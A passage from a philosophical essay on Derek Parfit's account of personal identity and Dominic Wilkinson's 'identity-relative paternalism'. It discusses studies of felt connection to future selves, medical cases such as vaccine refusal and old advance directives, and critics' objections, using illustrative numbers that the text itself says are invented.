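The experiment closest to Parfit's comparison is by Emily Pronin, Christopher Olivola and Kathleen Kennedy (2008). As Bartels and Rips describe it, one group decided how much of an unpleasant liquid to drink for science during the session, another how much they would drink next semester, and a third how much the next participant would have to drink. People assigned similar amounts to their later selves and to the stranger, and less to their present selves. An online summary, *You today, someone else tomorrow*, gives the amounts as close to half a cup for the later self or the other student and well under a quarter of a cup for the present self.

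This result fits Parfit's explanation badly, because next semester is only months away. A student's memories, beliefs and plans will mostly last until then, so weak connectedness can't be the reason she treats her later self like a stranger. More likely, a bad taste months from now doesn't feel quite real to her, just as another person's doesn't.

The Templeton Foundation reports a similar finding by Burum and Gilbert. People who expected to change teams left their future selves a lot of boring work. Changing teams changes hardly any of a person's memories or convictions, yet it was enough to make the later self seem like somebody else.

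The psychologist Hal Hershfield, who published the study with circles as Ersner-Hershfield, told Nautilus that emotionally "we really consider that future self as if it's another person." The American survey makes this hard to accept about the selves we will be within the next five years. Even where it is true, it describes how people feel about their future selves and doesn't show that those selves are other people.

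### When other people say "she's not the same person"

Researchers have also studied which changes make a person seem to be someone else. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) gave participants stories about people whose behaviour had changed, for example through apathy or agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise objects. They also used a version of the brain-transplant case from philosophy. According to *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, participants treated moral traits as more central to identity than other mental faculties.

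Strohminger and Nichols then studied real cases. They asked relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, other dementias or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement) how much the patient still seemed like the same person. *Putting your money where your self is* reports that changes in the patient's morality strongly influenced the answers. It also mentions a study by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, who asked people what would make them see themselves as a different person. Ideas about right and wrong mattered a lot, more than money or looks.

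Later work has supported the importance of moral traits but raised doubts about what people's answers mean. A daughter who says that her father is "not the same person" may mean only that he is very different. *The moral self and moral duties* argues that such answers partly reflect beliefs about identity, but concedes that its experiment could not fully separate those beliefs from judgements of similarity. It also points out that people regard patients with dementia as the same person even after they have lost many memories.

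These participants gave memory less weight than character. If they are right, a smoker who is as kind and honest at sixty-eight as he was at eighteen is still closely tied to his younger self, even if he has forgotten most of his teens. If Parfit is right to count memories, the tie is much weaker. Surveys can't settle who is right, because the question is which links give someone a reason to care about his own future, and most people could be wrong about that.

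### Days, ten years and forty years

Psychological connectedness is nearly complete over days or weeks. If people's rankings on personality traits hardly change in a year, they change even less in a week. Many people still neglect their interests over such short periods, but this is ordinary impatience. It does not suggest that the person who suffers for it next week is someone else in any sense that matters.

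The evidence suggests that after ten years a person has changed but is still closely connected to their earlier self. The correlation in personality is around two-thirds, the averages have moved by about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and most Americans feel close to their selves five years away. But the medical students' correlation had already fallen to .56 after six years, which suggests that people change faster when they are young, and a conversion or a brain disease can change someone of any age in much less time. We can't tell from these figures whether half of the direct links survive the decade, which was Parfit's test for strong connectedness.

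Estimates for forty years depend on projection. The correlation in personality is probably higher than the .2 that a constant rate of change would give, but the exact number is unreliable. Felt connection seems to fall steeply at first and then flatten out. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, questioned 461 American adults about periods of up to ten years and found that a hyperbola fitted the answers best. If the feeling halves in the first ten years, a hyperbola leaves a fifth of it after forty, whereas halving every decade would leave a sixteenth. Older people's curves were flatter, so a fifty-year-old may feel more connected to life at ninety than an eighteen-year-old does to life at fifty-eight.

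Parfit's premise is therefore believable for harms that arrive after several decades, especially when the person choosing is young. But the man of sixty-eight still has some of the eighteen-year-old smoker's memories and character. This makes him much closer to the smoker than a stranger would be, since a stranger has none of the smoker's memories and the correlation between the personalities of two random strangers is zero.

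## What rule would protect future selves, and what would it forbid?

Parfit wanted society to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. He did not say how weak the connection to a future self must be before this applies, so a doctor or a legislator needs a more exact rule.

Wilkinson proposed a rule to protect future selves in the paper that introduced identity-relative paternalism. He mostly discusses patients who refuse treatment, because a refusal usually harms nobody else, though vaccination is an exception. A patient who demands a harmful treatment may also use up resources that other patients need, which gives doctors a separate reason to refuse.

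### Three refusals

James is in his late fifties, and his health problems would make COVID-19 dangerous for him. Several of his friends and relatives have been seriously ill during the pandemic, and two have died. He still refuses the vaccine, because he believes it contains a microchip that would track him.

Jenny is expecting her first child, which is lying sideways in the womb, a position that often requires a caesarean. She has been reading an online forum and plans to give birth at home, far from a hospital, with no midwife or doctor.

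John is a healthy man of fifty who collapses at a party. In his twenties he was briefly infatuated with a novel whose main character makes decisions by rolling dice. He rolled dice to fill in an advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person refuses if he later can't speak for himself. The result was to refuse resuscitation. John registered the directive with his doctor. He gave up the dice long ago and never looked at the document again.

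Wilkinson assumes that all three had the mental capacity to decide. Doctors might argue with them, or even ask for a psychiatric assessment, but would probably respect the refusals.

He then has someone else make each harmful decision. James now has an intellectual disability and does not speak, and his mother, Mary, refuses the vaccine for him because of the microchips. Jenny has severe agoraphobia and lacks the capacity to choose, so a judge, Michelle, decides for her. Michelle has been reading the same kind of forum and chooses an unattended home birth. John's husband, Michael, has just discovered the dice novel. He rolls a dice and asks the other guests not to call an ambulance.

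Here almost anyone would overrule the decision. Mill's two reasons for protecting liberty don't justify respecting the decisions of Mary, Michelle or Michael. Nobody would let Michael leave John on the floor because choosing develops Michael's judgement, or because he knows John well. Those reasons are also weak in the original cases, since a person learns nothing from a fatal mistake and James is plainly wrong about the microchip. Wilkinson argues that if we respect James's refusal, we do so because he has a right to be imprudent. That right depends on the distinction between oneself and other people, which reductionism weakens.

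The cases in each pair differ in more than the identity of the victim. Vaccinating the first James forces a needle into the man who objects, whereas overruling Mary puts it into James's arm and not hers. Mary and Michelle also have the power to decide only so that they can look after the patient, so overruling them takes away none of their freedom to run their own lives. The pairs show that a person's right to make a harmful decision for himself does not extend to making it for someone else, but the reason may have nothing to do with personal identity.

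### Near harms and distant harms

Wilkinson saw two ways to turn Parfit's argument into a rule. *Time-neutral paternalism* would stop people from doing to themselves, now or later, what "it would be wrong for them to do to others." Nobody may inflict these harms on another person for these reasons, so James, Jenny and John may not inflict them on themselves. *Identity-relative paternalism* would apply the same test only to harms that fall on a future self, and only where "there are weakened prudential unity relations between the current and future self."

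In this phrase, the relations that matter are mainly connectedness and continuity. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* notes that the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose work the term draws on, also includes the capacity for consciousness. Continuity holds in all three of Wilkinson's cases unless something goes medically wrong, so connectedness has to distinguish them.

James would probably fall ill soon after refusing, while he is still strongly connected to the man who refused. John's directive is more than twenty years old, and his tastes and priorities have probably changed a good deal. The rule therefore supports resuscitating John more strongly than vaccinating James.

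Jenny is harder to place because only a short time separates her choice from the harm. Wilkinson puts her between the two men. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls some events "transformative" because they change what a person values in ways she could not have imagined beforehand. Paul's examples range from becoming a parent to becoming a vampire. Jenny might also lose the baby. Wilkinson cites a news report about a woman whose baby died after a birth of this kind. She later said, "I think I brainwashed myself with the internet."

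A loss like this could overturn a mother's opinions, but she would still have almost all her memories and most of her traits and beliefs from the week before. If all these links count, Jenny is much closer to James than to John. To keep her in the middle, Wilkinson has to give special weight to links such as ideals and outlook. Parfit gives him some support, writing that we might speak of an earlier self after a significant change in someone's character, style of life or ideals. But if that is the important change, Jenny's case depends on a change in her values, and the number of links that survive matters much less.

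### A flat line and a falling line

The rule may have no reason to treat distant harms differently. Wilkinson points out that Parfit's two reasons for calling self-harm wrong, total welfare and a special duty to oneself, apply as much to harms next week as to harms forty years from now. In terms of total welfare, shortening John's life is just as bad whether he dies soon after signing the directive or decades later.

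Parfit's discussion of future generations supports part of this. He imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and he thought the delay was no excuse. He added that if we discounted deaths by 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. These examples show that a harm doesn't matter less simply because it comes later, but not that a special duty to oneself stays constant as one's connections to a future self weaken. If that duty resembled our duties to relatives, it would weaken too.

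Wilkinson illustrates his view with a graph. The time at which the harm occurs runs along the bottom, and the height of each line is the strength of a reason to avoid it. The moral reason is a level line, while the prudential reason, which comes from the person's concern for himself, may fall as the connections weaken. The graph has no numbers, but a simple formula can express the idea. This is a reconstruction and not Wilkinson's own notation. Let *H* be the size of the harm, and let *c* be the person's connectedness to the self who will suffer it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Then:

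- prudential reason to avoid the harm = *cH*
- moral reason to avoid the harm = *H*

The difference between them is (1 − *c*)*H*. The table shows this difference for the three patients, using an invented value of *c* for each and the same harm of 100.

| Patient | *c* | Prudential reason | Moral reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0.95 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Jenny | 0.70 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
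| John | 0.30 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

This version discounts concern more steeply than the earlier smoker example, where continuity supplied half the reason for concern. If continuity supplied half here too, John's prudential reason would be 65 and the difference would be 35.

Wilkinson says that reductionism "unmasks" a moral reason to protect John that was there all along, rather than creating one. Nobody needs to mention this reason while a person has strong reasons of his own to look after himself, but it remains when those reasons fade.

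But both lines on the graph represent reasons *against* the harm. James has strong prudential and moral reasons to be vaccinated, while the young John had a weak prudential reason and a strong moral reason to leave resuscitation open. If these reasons simply add up, they total 195 against James's choice and 130 against John's. The graph alone can't explain why doctors should defer to James and overrule John, so Wilkinson needs a further argument.

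### Does Parfit's later theory of reasons support deference?

Wilkinson recognised that the two kinds of reason coincide in these cases, but argued that they diverge from the patient's point of view. James thinks the vaccine would harm him, now and later. A doctor who vaccinates him anyway puts impartial concern for James's welfare above James's own judgement of what is good for him. Medical ethicists usually describe this as a conflict between beneficence and autonomy.

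Wilkinson compares this conflict with what Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick held that when a person's own good conflicts with what would be best impartially, it is rational to choose either, because there is no way to weigh one against the other. If the same is true of autonomy and beneficence, doctors may always put autonomy first, as they more or less do now when a competent patient refuses treatment.

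In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit replied that the two kinds of reason can be compared, though only roughly. He called his position the wide value-based objective view. It is "wide" because it includes both impartial reasons and partial ones, which concern a person's own good and that of people close to him. It is "value-based" and "objective" because it holds that reasons come from facts about what is good or bad, not from what the person happens to want. Suppose a man can either save a stranger's life or save himself from an injury. Parfit thought the man had sufficient reason to do either, whether he would lose one finger or both legs. But he would not have sufficient reason to let the stranger die to avoid a small flesh wound. In *Conflicting Reasons* (2016), Parfit still held that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, although he allowed that we sometimes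 have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly.

Wilkinson applies this to time. While the harm is near, the patient's prudential reasons are strong, and doctors should defer to his judgement. As connectedness weakens, the impartial reasons may outweigh the prudential ones. He thinks this also explains what is wrong with time-neutral paternalism, which considers the impartial perspective but not the person's own.

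The argument doesn't work for James, because Parfit's view is about the reasons a person really has. There is no microchip, so the facts favour the vaccine from James's own point of view as much as from anyone else's. Since nothing favours his refusal, there is no conflict to resolve. The main rival theory bases reasons on desires, but in the version Parfit opposed, what counts is what someone would want after fully informed and rational deliberation. A fully informed James would presumably want the vaccine. Wilkinson can restore the conflict by counting reasons as James sees them, but then he can't rely on a theory that ignores mistaken beliefs.

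A real conflict arises when the choice brings a benefit. Take the earlier smoker, whose pleasure was worth 10 and whose later harm was 15. Smoking is impartially bad, whoever the old man is. Given the smoker's present concerns, it becomes worthwhile when 15*c* is less than 10, which means *c* is below two-thirds. But if the comparison is as rough as Parfit thought, the gap between 10 and 15 is small, and the smoker may have sufficient reason either to smoke or not to. If the harm is 100, the gap is large, but smoking serves his present concerns only when *c* is below a tenth. Parfit's view therefore supports overriding someone's prudential reasons only when the harm is great and the connection is almost gone.

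Michael Smith disputes the theory itself, arguing in *Desires, Values, Reasons, and the Dualism of Practical Reason* that Parfit's value-based conception of reasons points strongly towards a view like Sidgwick's. If Smith is right, a weak connection to a future self would not make impartial reasons decisive, and Wilkinson's own reasoning would lead back to respecting every competent refusal.

A simpler defence of deferring to James needs no theory of reasons. Mill gave people authority over themselves. If a later self can be more or less the same person in the ways that matter, perhaps authority over him also comes in degrees. James would then have nearly full authority over the man who might fall ill next month, and the young John would have had much less over a man of fifty. This would explain the rule, but it assumes that authority over a later self weakens along with concern for him,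 which Feinberg would deny.

### The refused liver

Identity-relative paternalism as first stated would permit too much, as Wilkinson shows with the following case. Abel has severe liver failure, a rare tissue type and little chance of receiving a liver from a dead donor. His brother Cain is the only close relative who could donate part of a liver to him. The operation would probably help Abel and would carry a relatively low risk for Cain, but Cain refuses.

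Even someone who thinks Cain behaves badly would not strap him to an operating table. Similarly, Wilkinson thinks people ought to give blood, but we would not force them to. Parfit overlooked this when he moved from wrongness to coercion, and so did Wilkinson in the first version of the rule.

His final version, the *identity-relative paternalistic intervention* principle, keeps the condition about weakened relations but changes the test. People should be stopped from doing to such a future self "what it would be justified to prevent them from doing to others." The rule now borrows its limits from whatever we already accept about protecting other people. The three versions give these verdicts:

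| Rule | James's vaccine | Jenny's home birth | John's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-neutral paternalism | Overrule | Overrule | Overrule |
| Identity-relative paternalism | Respect | Perhaps overrule | Overrule |
| Identity-relative paternalistic intervention | Respect | No forced caesarean, but perhaps milder steps | Overrule |

The caesarean is still forbidden, because we would not perform major surgery on one person for the sake of another. Jenny's case already involves another person, since the baby's position endangers its life as well as hers. If surgeons may not operate on her to save the baby, it is hard to see how they could do so to save a later Jenny from grief.

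John's case is different, although resuscitation is also physically forceful. Doctors would be treating the later self, who is the one on the floor, for his own benefit. The young man who signed the directive would not be touched. Nobody is in the position of Cain, who would have to undergo an operation for someone else.

### What doctors and states could do

The new test still allows less intrusive measures. Some states require vaccinations to protect other people. Wilkinson argues that if this is justified, a state could also require a vaccine that protects a distant future self. His argument would not cover James, whose greatest risk is in the short term, but it might cover the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which prevents cervical cancer later in life. The example is a fairly weak test of Mill's principle, because health services usually give this vaccine to children, whom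 Mill exempted, and because people can pass the virus on to others.

Doctors could also refuse a treatment that a patient asks for. A surgeon may decline an operation that would injure a third party, so by the same reasoning she may decline one that would injure the patient's distant future self. Refusing interferes with the patient much less than forcing treatment on him, since he keeps control of his body and loses only the surgeon's help.

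In *Should GPs be identity relative paternalists?*, Richard Armitage (2023) applied the rule to cases from general practice. Maggie, who is 65, has symptoms of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. She refuses steroids because they may make her gain weight, and she soon loses her sight. Donna, a 31-year-old heavy smoker, avoids cervical screening because she expects it to be uncomfortable, and has advanced cancer eighteen months later. Alan smokes forty cigarettes a day at 23, turns down a programme to help him stop, and dies of lung cancer 35 years later.

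Armitage concludes that the rule gives the strongest case for interfering with Alan, a moderate one for Donna and the weakest for Maggie, whereas an ordinary paternalist would start with Maggie. He finds the rule's ranking odd because a doctor would have to let Maggie go blind, which was imminent and almost certain, while possibly overruling Alan to prevent a cancer he might never have developed.

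Donna probably belongs with Maggie. People's personalities hardly change in a year, so eighteen months is a very short time for someone to become a different self. It is also unclear what overruling Alan would involve. His doctor could hardly force him to attend the programme. To protect a man's neighbours from smoke, we would normally stop him from smoking near them rather than make him attend a programme. Treating Alan's future self like a neighbour suggests restrictions on buying or smoking cigarettes, which are matters for legislators more than for doctors.

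The final test also matters outside medicine. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* discusses the philosopher Michael Cholbi's example of a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult child from drinking. She could run an elaborate campaign of censorship so that alcohol never seems worth choosing. The paper argues that interfering with the child's values in this way would not be wrong, since it would not be wrong if it protected someone else. But protecting someone else doesn't justify every method. We may take a drunk driver's keys to save pedestrians, but few people would approve of secretly controlling what he reads for the rest of his life. Under Wilkinson's last principle, the mother could not use such censorship to protect her child's future self either.

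Applying the rule requires estimating how much someone will change. Wilkinson admits that there is no clear boundary between a near and a far future self, but replies that practical ethics is full of vague boundaries. He points out that Mill's harm principle already requires people to weigh how serious a harm is. This is a fair reply, but the harm principle usually leaves no doubt about who the victim is, and the new rule makes that uncertain too.

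Wilkinson also replies to the worry that paternalists make mistakes and abuse their power. He notes that families and doctors already decide for patients who can't decide for themselves, and we respond to those risks by asking them to take care. People can also neglect their own future selves, which he compares to elder abuse. The comparison with incompetent patients is weaker than it looks, because an unconscious man needs someone else to decide for him and a smoker doesn't.

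### When an old directive stops binding

Wilkinson's most practical proposal concerns documents like John's. Clinicians already have to consider whether a patient may have changed his mind since signing, and some official advice suggests a review every two years or so. Wilkinson would go further and remove a directive's legal force if nobody had formally reviewed it after a certain period. Doctors would then treat it like the views of a close relative, as relevant but not binding, and could act against it if that was in the patient's best interests.

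He does not say how long the period should be. If the purpose is to track connectedness, the young should probably have a shorter period, since they seem to change faster. Expiry could harm people who do not change. A woman who refused blood transfusions on religious grounds at 30, and believes the same at 60, could receive blood against her will because she forgot to renew a form. A reminder from her doctor would avoid this with little effort. A reminder would also have dealt with John's case, since he could have withdrawn the directive at any time in more than twenty years.

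Dementia is a harder case because the patient can no longer review her directive. If weak connections undermine old directives, they might seem to undermine a directive about dementia even more, but Wilkinson hesitates because it is very hard to know what the later self wants. One option is to follow the earlier self's wishes because she was more autonomous. Another is to treat those wishes like a close relative's, and normally follow them but override any that would clearly harm the patient now, such as a refusal of pain relief.

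### Death and disability

Wilkinson describes what he calls a potential paradox. If James refuses the vaccine and dies of COVID-19, the man who dies is closely connected to the man who refused, so Mill's principle protects his choice. But if he survives a cardiac arrest with brain damage, the survivor may be so different that he counts as a distant self, whom others could have protected. The rule may therefore permit a choice that kills James but not one that leaves him disabled. For the same reason, it does not support a ban on assisted suicide, even where a doctor has reason to think that the patient's life would be worth living.

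John's directive could also have led to his death, but the paradox does not arise in his case. The man who would die at the party already exists, and he is the later self of the person who signed.

Wilkinson considers whether doctors might vaccinate James for the sake of the different James who could exist in ten years if they saved him now. He replies that this future James would benefit from the vaccination but would not be harmed by its absence, because without it he would never exist. Choices in pregnancy raise a similar issue, and Wilkinson argues that concern for a future child can give a stronger reason to interfere with a choice that would leave the child impaired than with one that might end the pregnancy.

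This reply fits poorly with one of Parfit's two reasons for thinking self-harm wrong, which is that it lowers total welfare. For that reason, James's death matters because nobody will now live the good years he would have had, whether or not the man who would have lived them counts as harmed. Anyone who relies on this reason can avoid the paradox, but would then have a case for overruling nearly every refusal that could deprive a patient of decades of worthwhile life, including James's.

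## Is the rule coherent, and does it forbid too much?

The Journal of Medical Ethics made Wilkinson's paper the feature article of its June 2023 issue and printed commentaries after it. In a short reply, Wilkinson noted that some commentators thought the rule would have implausible consequences, while others thought it would change nothing, because doctors can't predict how patients will change or because existing principles already lead to the same conclusions. Two of the critics raised a more basic doubt about whether the rule is coherent.

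### Is it still paternalism?

Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, starts from the obvious point that permissible paternalism has to be both permissible and paternalistic. If the smoker at eighteen and the man at sixty-eight are different individuals, others may be allowed to stop the smoker, but they do it to protect someone else, so it isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, stopping him is paternalism, but nobody can justify it by saying that the old man is someone else.

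Wilkinson acknowledged that a reductionist could describe such interference as paternalism or as protecting someone else, and he chose to call it paternalism. The choice affects what he has shown about Mill. If the interference protects someone else, Mill's principle is correct and people have applied it too narrowly. Yet Wilkinson concluded, against Mill, that states and doctors may use power over competent adults for those adults' own benefit. Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein, in *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* (2023), describe his defence as provisionally accepting Mill's principle.

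*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, written after the commentaries, answers a similar objection by noting that people often interfere for several reasons at once. A public health law may protect both the people it restricts and their neighbours, and we may still call it paternalistic. So someone could stop the smoker partly for his own sake and partly for the sake of a later self who is almost another person. This reply works only on a loose definition of paternalism, because the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia requires that the person interfering act *only* for the other's good. Even on the looser definition, the reason that makes the interference permissible is the one that isn't paternalistic, so Saunders could raise his dilemma again.

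Saunders himself mentions a better way out of the dilemma, Parfit's denial that identity is all or nothing. Parfit distinguished continuity from connectedness. Continuity makes the old man the same person as the smoker, so stopping the smoker is for the smoker's own good and therefore paternalistic. The justification appeals to the weak connectedness between the earlier and later stages of his life, which doesn't require a second person. The dilemma arises only if a single relation has to settle both whether the intervention is paternalistic and whether it is justified, so the rule avoids it. But this reply weakens Wilkinson's appeal to the harm principle, because there is now strictly no other person to protect. He can no longer rely on the claim that the smoker harms "others", and has to show that weak connectedness itself reduces a person's right to decide.

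The same pair of relations helps with a puzzle that Wilkinson raised about Jenny, who plans a home birth with no midwife. Suppose her baby dies and the loss transforms her. It is unclear whether the bereaved Jenny is worse off than she would have been, because if she had gone to hospital, a different later Jenny would have existed. Parfit's non-identity problem has the same form. When parents choose to conceive one child rather than a healthier one, the child they have can't complain if his life is worth living, since otherwise he would never have existed. Wilkinson replies that physical and psychological continuity link the bereaved Jenny to the woman who made the choice. He seems right that she, unlike the child, can therefore say that her own life would have gone better.

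*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* suggests that weak connectedness might justify interference not by creating a new victim but by acting as a modifier, a fact that strengthens or weakens a reason without being a reason itself. If I like coffee, that is a reason to go to the café. A half-price offer strengthens that reason, but it would give me no reason to go if I disliked coffee. Similarly, a weak connection to a later self weakens the reason against interfering without itself being a reason to interfere.

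The paper gives no formula, but its idea can be written as one. Let *R* be the weight of a person's claim to make her own decision, and *c* her connectedness to the self who will bear the harm *H*. Interference is justified only if *H* is greater than *cR*. Suppose *R* is 150 and each harm is 100, and take the earlier invented connectedness figures for the three patients. James's claim to refuse the vaccine weighs 0.95 × 150, or about 143, so his doctors should respect it. Jenny's weighs 105, which only just outweighs the harm. The young John's claim to refuse resuscitation at fifty weighs 45, so the doctors should revive him. Wilkinson's own graph couldn't produce this combination of results.

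### The oboist

Schantz's objection is that the rule can forbid every option a person has. Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, imagines an acclaimed oboist, A, who has a condition that will quickly destroy her hearing and the use of her hands, and will kill her within the year. Drug Z would slow the loss of hearing and dexterity but would shorten her life by some months. She would like as much time as possible with her family, but she expects that months without music would be fairly joyless. Her choice could lead to any of four later selves:

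- A1 took the drug, played to the end and died content.
- A2 took the drug and came to regret it. She found that her joy had come from sharing music with people she loved, and she wished she had had more time with them.
- A3 refused the drug, lost her music and was happy with her family and friends.
- A4 refused the drug, found her last months empty and wished that she had kept her music.

Schantz then applies the rule to A, who puts music before time with her family. A2 has the opposite priority, so the relations between them are weaker. We would stop A from cutting short another person's life and time with her family, so the rule justifies preventing A from taking the drug. But if A puts her family first, A4 has the opposite priority. We would stop A from robbing another person of music in her last months, so the rule also justifies preventing A from refusing the drug. Schantz thinks this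 happens in nearly every important choice, since nearly every option might harm some later self.

A and her possible later selves are a poor example of weak connectedness, because they are at most a year apart and share almost all their memories, traits and attachments. Schantz infers a weaker relation from one reversed priority. Even the reversal is doubtful in A2's case, because she seems to have discovered what A had enjoyed all along. Schantz makes a similar point when he writes that people in A's position may "get it wrong". A's error is then a mistake about her present values and has little to do with a change of identity.

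But the problem returns over longer periods. A woman of thirty who is deciding whether to have children may, whichever she chooses, become a woman of seventy who wishes she had chosen differently, and the connections between the two really may be weak. Harm to other people can raise the same problem. An engineer who must send floodwater towards one of two villages will harm somebody whatever he does, and we ask which harm is worse rather than conclude that the harm principle is incoherent. Wilkinson's final rule forbids only what it would be *justified* to prevent someone from doing to others, and it is not justified to stop the engineer from flooding one village if that means flooding a bigger one. Schantz applies this test to each option separately, as if the other did no harm.

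To compare the options, multiply each harm by its probability. The figures below are invented.

| A's choice | Later self who regrets it | Chance | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | A2 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Refuse the drug | A4 | 50% | 50 | 25 |

Refusing now does 13 more units of expected harm than taking the drug, so under the rule there is an objection to refusing but none to taking it, which removes the contradiction. The objection is also too weak to justify interference. If A's connectedness to A4 is 0.9, her claim to decide weighs 0.9 × 150 = 135, far more than the expected harm of 13 that interference would prevent.

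Schantz expected his opponents to weigh probability and severity, and replied that they would need "knowledge of the future which borders on omniscience", because it is almost impossible to predict how a major event will change someone's values. A person who recovers from a serious illness may value her independence more, or she may come to value depending on the people she loves. The table partly supports him. If the chance of A2's regret were 45 per cent, taking the drug would do the greater expected harm, and no doctor can tell a 20 per cent chance from a 45 per cent chance in such a case.

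But applying the rule only requires knowing which option is worse, and sometimes one is much worse. Suppose smoking gives someone a 20 per cent chance of a lung disease with a severity of 100, while not smoking gives him a 5 per cent chance of regret with a severity of 5. The expected harms are 20 and 0.25, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the ranking. Where the options are too close to compare, the rule gives no reason to interfere, so the person decides. Schantz is therefore right that the rule can't settle choices about music and family, or most of the other choices by which people shape their lives, but wrong that it can't settle whether smoking is worse.

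He also considered the reply that he had treated two cases as one, the first in which A prefers music and the second in which she prefers her family. He rejected it because a person facing such a choice is often unsure what she values most. That is a fair answer, and the uncertainty is a good reason to compare the options instead of judging each against a fixed priority.

A second problem is that the comparison counts the regrets of A2 and A4 but ignores the happiness of A1 and A3. If A1's contentment is worth 30 and A3's is worth 80, taking the drug has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 12 = 12, and refusing it has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 − 25 = 15. Refusing is better overall, but the rule favours the drug because it counts only harms. It would be strange to push a dying woman away from the option with the better prospects. But if the rule counts gains as well, it compares expected welfare,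 as a utilitarian doctor would for any patient, and personal identity no longer affects which option comes out best.

Identity then matters only through *cR*, the weight of the person's claim to decide. For a closely connected later self, that claim stops the rule from simply maximising welfare. At a connectedness of 0.05, the claim weighs only 7.5, so an advantage of eight units would override it. This goes too far, since people are free to do some things that harm strangers, as when a shopkeeper ruins a rival by selling better bread. The formula needs a minimum weight for liberty that doesn't depend on connectedness, or the rule would restrict how people treat their distant selves more strictly than the law restricts how they treat their neighbours.

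### Sacrifices that cost more later

Beth decides to donate a kidney. The later Beth will lack a kidney, face the immediate risks of surgery, and have a somewhat higher long-term risk of illness, including kidney failure. Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein point out that we would stop someone from doing this to a third party, for example by stealing a kidney. They conclude that Wilkinson's rule would forbid Beth's gift, which most people admire.

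The limit that Wilkinson drew from Cain's refusal is no defence here, because it protects people who don't want an operation and Beth wants one. A surgeon can stop her just by refusing to operate, which Wilkinson's rule allows.

Most of the harm to Beth comes early, however. She loses the kidney on the day of the operation and faces the surgical risks that week, when she is still almost completely connected to the woman who volunteered. The rule does not apply to these harms, only to the long-term risk, which falls on a distant self. Suppose the donation adds two percentage points to her chance of kidney failure at seventy. The fair comparison is with someone who exposes a stranger to a risk of that size to save a life, as an ambulance driver does when he speeds through a town. We don't stop him. So the rule would probably let Beth donate, and the comparison with stealing a kidney misleads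 because it counts the early harms too.

*Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* also makes distinct selves sound more common than they are on Parfit's view. Its example is Alice, who remembers very little of the previous day or any day before it, and who was once courageous but is now cowardly. Her psychological continuity has broken down, which rarely happens through ageing and doesn't happen through donating a kidney.

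The objection is stronger when the harm is large and comes mostly late in life. Consider a woman who gives up paid work at 25 to look after her disabled brother, and who at 65 is poor and worn out. We would not let her take a stranger's pension to pay for her brother's care. If her later self is relevantly like a stranger, the rule seems to forbid her choice. Yet it would allow her to run into a burning house to save him, because the woman who might die there is closely connected to the woman who chose to go in. Few people would accept a rule that is harder on the carer than on the rescuer just because the harm to the carer comes later.

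Parfit's exception for people with a good reason helped keep the rule from forbidding too much. Wilkinson dropped that exception in the final wording and adopted whatever limits apply to harming others. Those limits are stricter, because a good cause seldom entitles anyone to use another person's savings.

A second modifier, from *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, could help. In the paper's example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that he doesn't need to stay alive. The doctors could hypnotise him so that the thought of objecting never occurs to him, or so that he is paralysed and can't get away. Both seem very hard to justify, and the paper suggests that this is because refusing blood matters so much to him. The more an aim matters to a person, the stronger the reason against interfering with it. If the carer's connectedness to her later self is 0.3 and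 *R* is 150, her claim weighs 45 and is outweighed by a harm of 100. If caring for her brother is so central to her life that *R* is 400, her claim weighs 120 and outweighs the harm.

This protects the carer, but it also protects anyone else with strong convictions. An ascetic who ruins his health at twenty by fasting is as deeply committed as she is, while a person who smokes out of habit has no such commitment. That may be the right result, but it means the rule would mostly restrict careless choices and leave alone many of the choices that do the most damage. In any case, the state could take the gentler option of paying into a pension for the carer, which would protect her later self without taking anything from her earlier one.

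### Wilkinson's cases about other people

Wilkinson's argument relies on comparing patients who refuse treatment with people, such as James's mother Mary, who refuse it for them. Braun (2023), in *Identity-relative paternalism fails to achieve its apparent goal*, replies that cases like Mary's are examples of failed surrogate decision-making rather than harm to others, because they involve someone badly using the power to decide for a patient.

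The difference matters because we can overrule a surrogate simply for choosing badly. An ordinary neighbour only has to avoid harming James; she doesn't owe him good decisions about his health. The harm principle covers what the neighbour may not do, and we learn little about that from Mary's case.

The best answer to Braun's criticism is to replace the surrogates with people who have no authority over John or James. Imagine a guest at John's party who rolls dice and then snatches the phone from someone calling an ambulance. We would stop him, and doing so would prevent harm to another person in the ordinary sense. The young John closely resembles this guest, because an advance directive also gets in the way of people who are trying to help. John's case therefore survives the criticism, but James's does not. A stranger could harm James by stealing his dose of vaccine, but when James refuses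 it, he only keeps a needle out of his own arm. The nearest comparison involving two people is Cain, who keeps a surgeon away from his own liver. The rule already respects James's refusal because his later self is so close, but on this comparison it should also respect many refusals whose harm comes much later.

Braun's description could also be used to argue that someone who signs a directive for an unconscious man of fifty really is a kind of surrogate, even when the man is himself. Wilkinson's proposal to treat an old directive like the views of a close relative fits this account. The young John would then have had a limited power over the man he would become, and used it carelessly. This is a plausible reason to resuscitate John, but it relies on a theory of trusteeship rather than on the rule's claim that his directive harms another person.

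### Doing harm and allowing it

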